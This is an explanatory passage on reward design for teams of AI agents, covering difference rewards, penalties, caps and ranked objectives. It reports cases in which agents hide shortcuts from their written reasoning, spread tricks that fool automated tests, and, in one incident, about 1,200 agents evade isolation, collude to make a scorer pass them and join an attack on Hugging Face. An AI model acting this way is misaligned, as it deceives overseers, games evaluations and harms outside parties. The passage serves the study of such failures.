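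Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, because an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. With a penalty of log(N + 1) for N robots, ten robots cause harm of 2.40, but each robot's difference reward includes a penalty of only log 11 − log 10 = 0.095. The ten individual penalties add up to 0.95, about 40% of the harm.

In a test with two real robots, the robots' paths included harmful states 40.3% of the time when they ignored side effects, 38.9% with difference rewards and 10.3% with RECON. This version of RECON also learned to predict penalties in situations the first plans hadn't covered, which may account for part of the gap. Even without this addition, RECON beat difference rewards in simulation.

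### Results that need both agents

Suppose instead that a job worth 10 needs both agents. Removing either one loses the whole 10, so each receives a difference reward of 10. The rewards add up to 20, which is correct for a training signal. If the job requires an effort of 6 from agent 1 and 1 from agent 2, the group gains 10 − 7 = 3. After subtracting its effort, agent 1 gets 10 − 6 = 4 from the difference reward, so it does its part. With a Shapley share of 5, it would get 5 − 6 = −1, so it would quit and the group would lose the gain of 3.

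The double credit causes problems when a designer uses it for something other than training. Paying the two agents their credit in money would cost 20 for a job worth 10. A designer who compared teams by total credit would also rank this pair above a single agent that produces 12.

If a harm requires both agents, each likewise receives the full penalty for it. This is useful because either agent can prevent the harm by stopping.

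### Penalties, limits and priorities

If the designer adds a penalty for a harm to G, agents will still cause the harm whenever it raises the rest of G by more than the penalty. For example, if the penalty for a leak is 10 but the leak lets the group produce 12 more, an agent trained on a factored reward will learn to leak. The designer then has to be confident that 10 is the right penalty.

A hard limit rules out such trades but can waste much of the allowed capacity. Suppose ten agents may emit 10 units between them and can't observe one another. The highest equal cap that guarantees they stay within the limit is 1 unit each. When only two agents are working, they can emit at most 2 units, although the limit allows 10. To share the allowance, the agents need either communication or a penalty per unit that rises when total emissions exceed the limit and falls when they don't. This penalty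 can swing up and down if the designer changes it faster than the agents respond.

Another option is to rank the objectives. Rustagi and Saisubramanian put each robot's task first and considered side effects only when choosing among plans that were equally good for the task. A robot therefore never takes a harmless route that is slightly worse for its task, however much damage that route would avoid. Rustagi and Saisubramanian note that some harm can remain for this reason even when every robot replans. Allowing the robots to give up a fixed amount of task performance would help, but the designer has to choose the amount. Ranking safety first has the opposite problem, because a robot will stand still if that is the only way to be perfectly safe.

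All these remedies require the designer to know about the harm, so none of them would have helped the bar's neighbours, whom the designer forgot. RECON's monitor, for example, needs a function that scores the side effects, and the designer has to write that function or learn it from human feedback.

### What happens when a penalty reaches the reasoning

A penalty can also change how agents describe their behaviour more than it changes the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

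| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably made it mention them less often. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

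The same effect can occur in messages between agents. If a judge lowers a planner's reward whenever its plan mentions a shortcut, the planner can raise its reward by keeping the shortcut without mentioning it. The solver and any human reading the messages then know less than before.

Leaving the reasoning unscored may not fully protect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, reports that in toy environments, penalising models for mentioning a form of cheating in their output also removed the mention from their reasoning. A designer who needs to monitor a team therefore has a reason to base rewards on checked results and to read the team's messages without scoring them.

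### Gamed tests that spread through a team

Teams of coding AIs are often trained with automated tests, so G is in effect the number of programs that pass. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one agent has learned to trick the tests. They trained small models on difficult programming problems, using a test program that submissions could manipulate. A stricter evaluator, which the models couldn't manipulate in the same ways, identified false passes.

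Other models without this training then received ten passing programs from a trained agent as examples for new problems. The table gives the percentage of their programs that tricked the tests.

| Model shown the examples | Examples from a Qwen agent | Examples from a Gemma agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

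The Qwen agent's trick looked like ordinary testing code, which may be why other models copied it more readily. GPT-5.5 resisted at first, but when it could revise failed programs after seeing the test results, it used a trick in 24.9% of those cases. The strategy also passed from planners to coders. Llama 3.3 70B tricked the tests on up to 40.9% of problems when the Qwen agent was its planner, compared with almost none when the planner was untrained.

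Whether a trick spreads or dies out depends on how hard the problems are. Suppose a small fraction x of the shared programs contain it, and each agent sees k of them:

1. The chance that an agent sees one example of the trick is about kx.
2. If it copies the trick with probability θ, it produces a false pass with probability about kxθ.
3. It produces an honest pass with probability u, so the fraction of false passes among its own passing programs is about (kθ/u)·x.

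The trick spreads when kθ/u is above 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of problems honestly and 1.67 if they solve 30%. Honest solutions dilute the trick on easy problems. Hu and colleagues found that on hard problems it could keep spreading after the original agent had left, and that in some chains the code gained more persuasive comments justifying it.

Orchestrators that chose agents partly by their record of passing tests often favoured the agent that tricked the tests, though they did not use the trick themselves. Separate reviewers blocked most false passes but also rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers became more lenient when they could see that a program had passed.

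Hu and colleagues trained the tricking agents one at a time, so they didn't test what a team would learn from a shared reward. The definition of a difference reward suggests that joint training would make the reviewers worse. If G counts passes on the faulty test, rejecting a false pass lowers G by 1, so a reviewer trained on a factored reward learns to accept false passes. The reviewer needs a reward based on a stricter test, even if that test takes too long to run on every program.

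### Giving up a task for the group

A group of agents can cooperate closely and still behave badly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they worked together to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

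Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. A factored reward would encourage this if G were the number of agents that pass. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. If the experiment ends the agent's own attempt, the expected value of G falls by 0.05 from that agent and rises by 2 from the others. The team reward and the difference reward both favour the experiment, while a reward for the agent's own result includes only the loss.

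The agents cooperated well by that G, but it leaves out both OpenAI's need for honest test results and the damage to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined quickly. These agents needed a reason to refuse the group, and making them more cooperative would not have prevented the harm.

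Nobody has established why the agents gave up their own chances. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University: training that makes models agreeable and so easy to persuade, examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, and training with a shared reward. OpenAI has said it trains teams of agents that communicate, and it believes that training led to earlier cases of agents finding unapproved channels. This fits the shared-reward explanation, but agents that had only learned to follow an orchestrator's assignments might behave the same way.

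If a shared reward were the cause, agents should sacrifice their tasks more often when the group stands to gain more. If they were following instructions or giving in to persuasion, the pressure on them should matter more than the gain. The incident included both volunteers and agents that others had pressed to take part, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. An experiment could test this by training copies of one model with different rewards, then varying the group's gain and the pressure independently.
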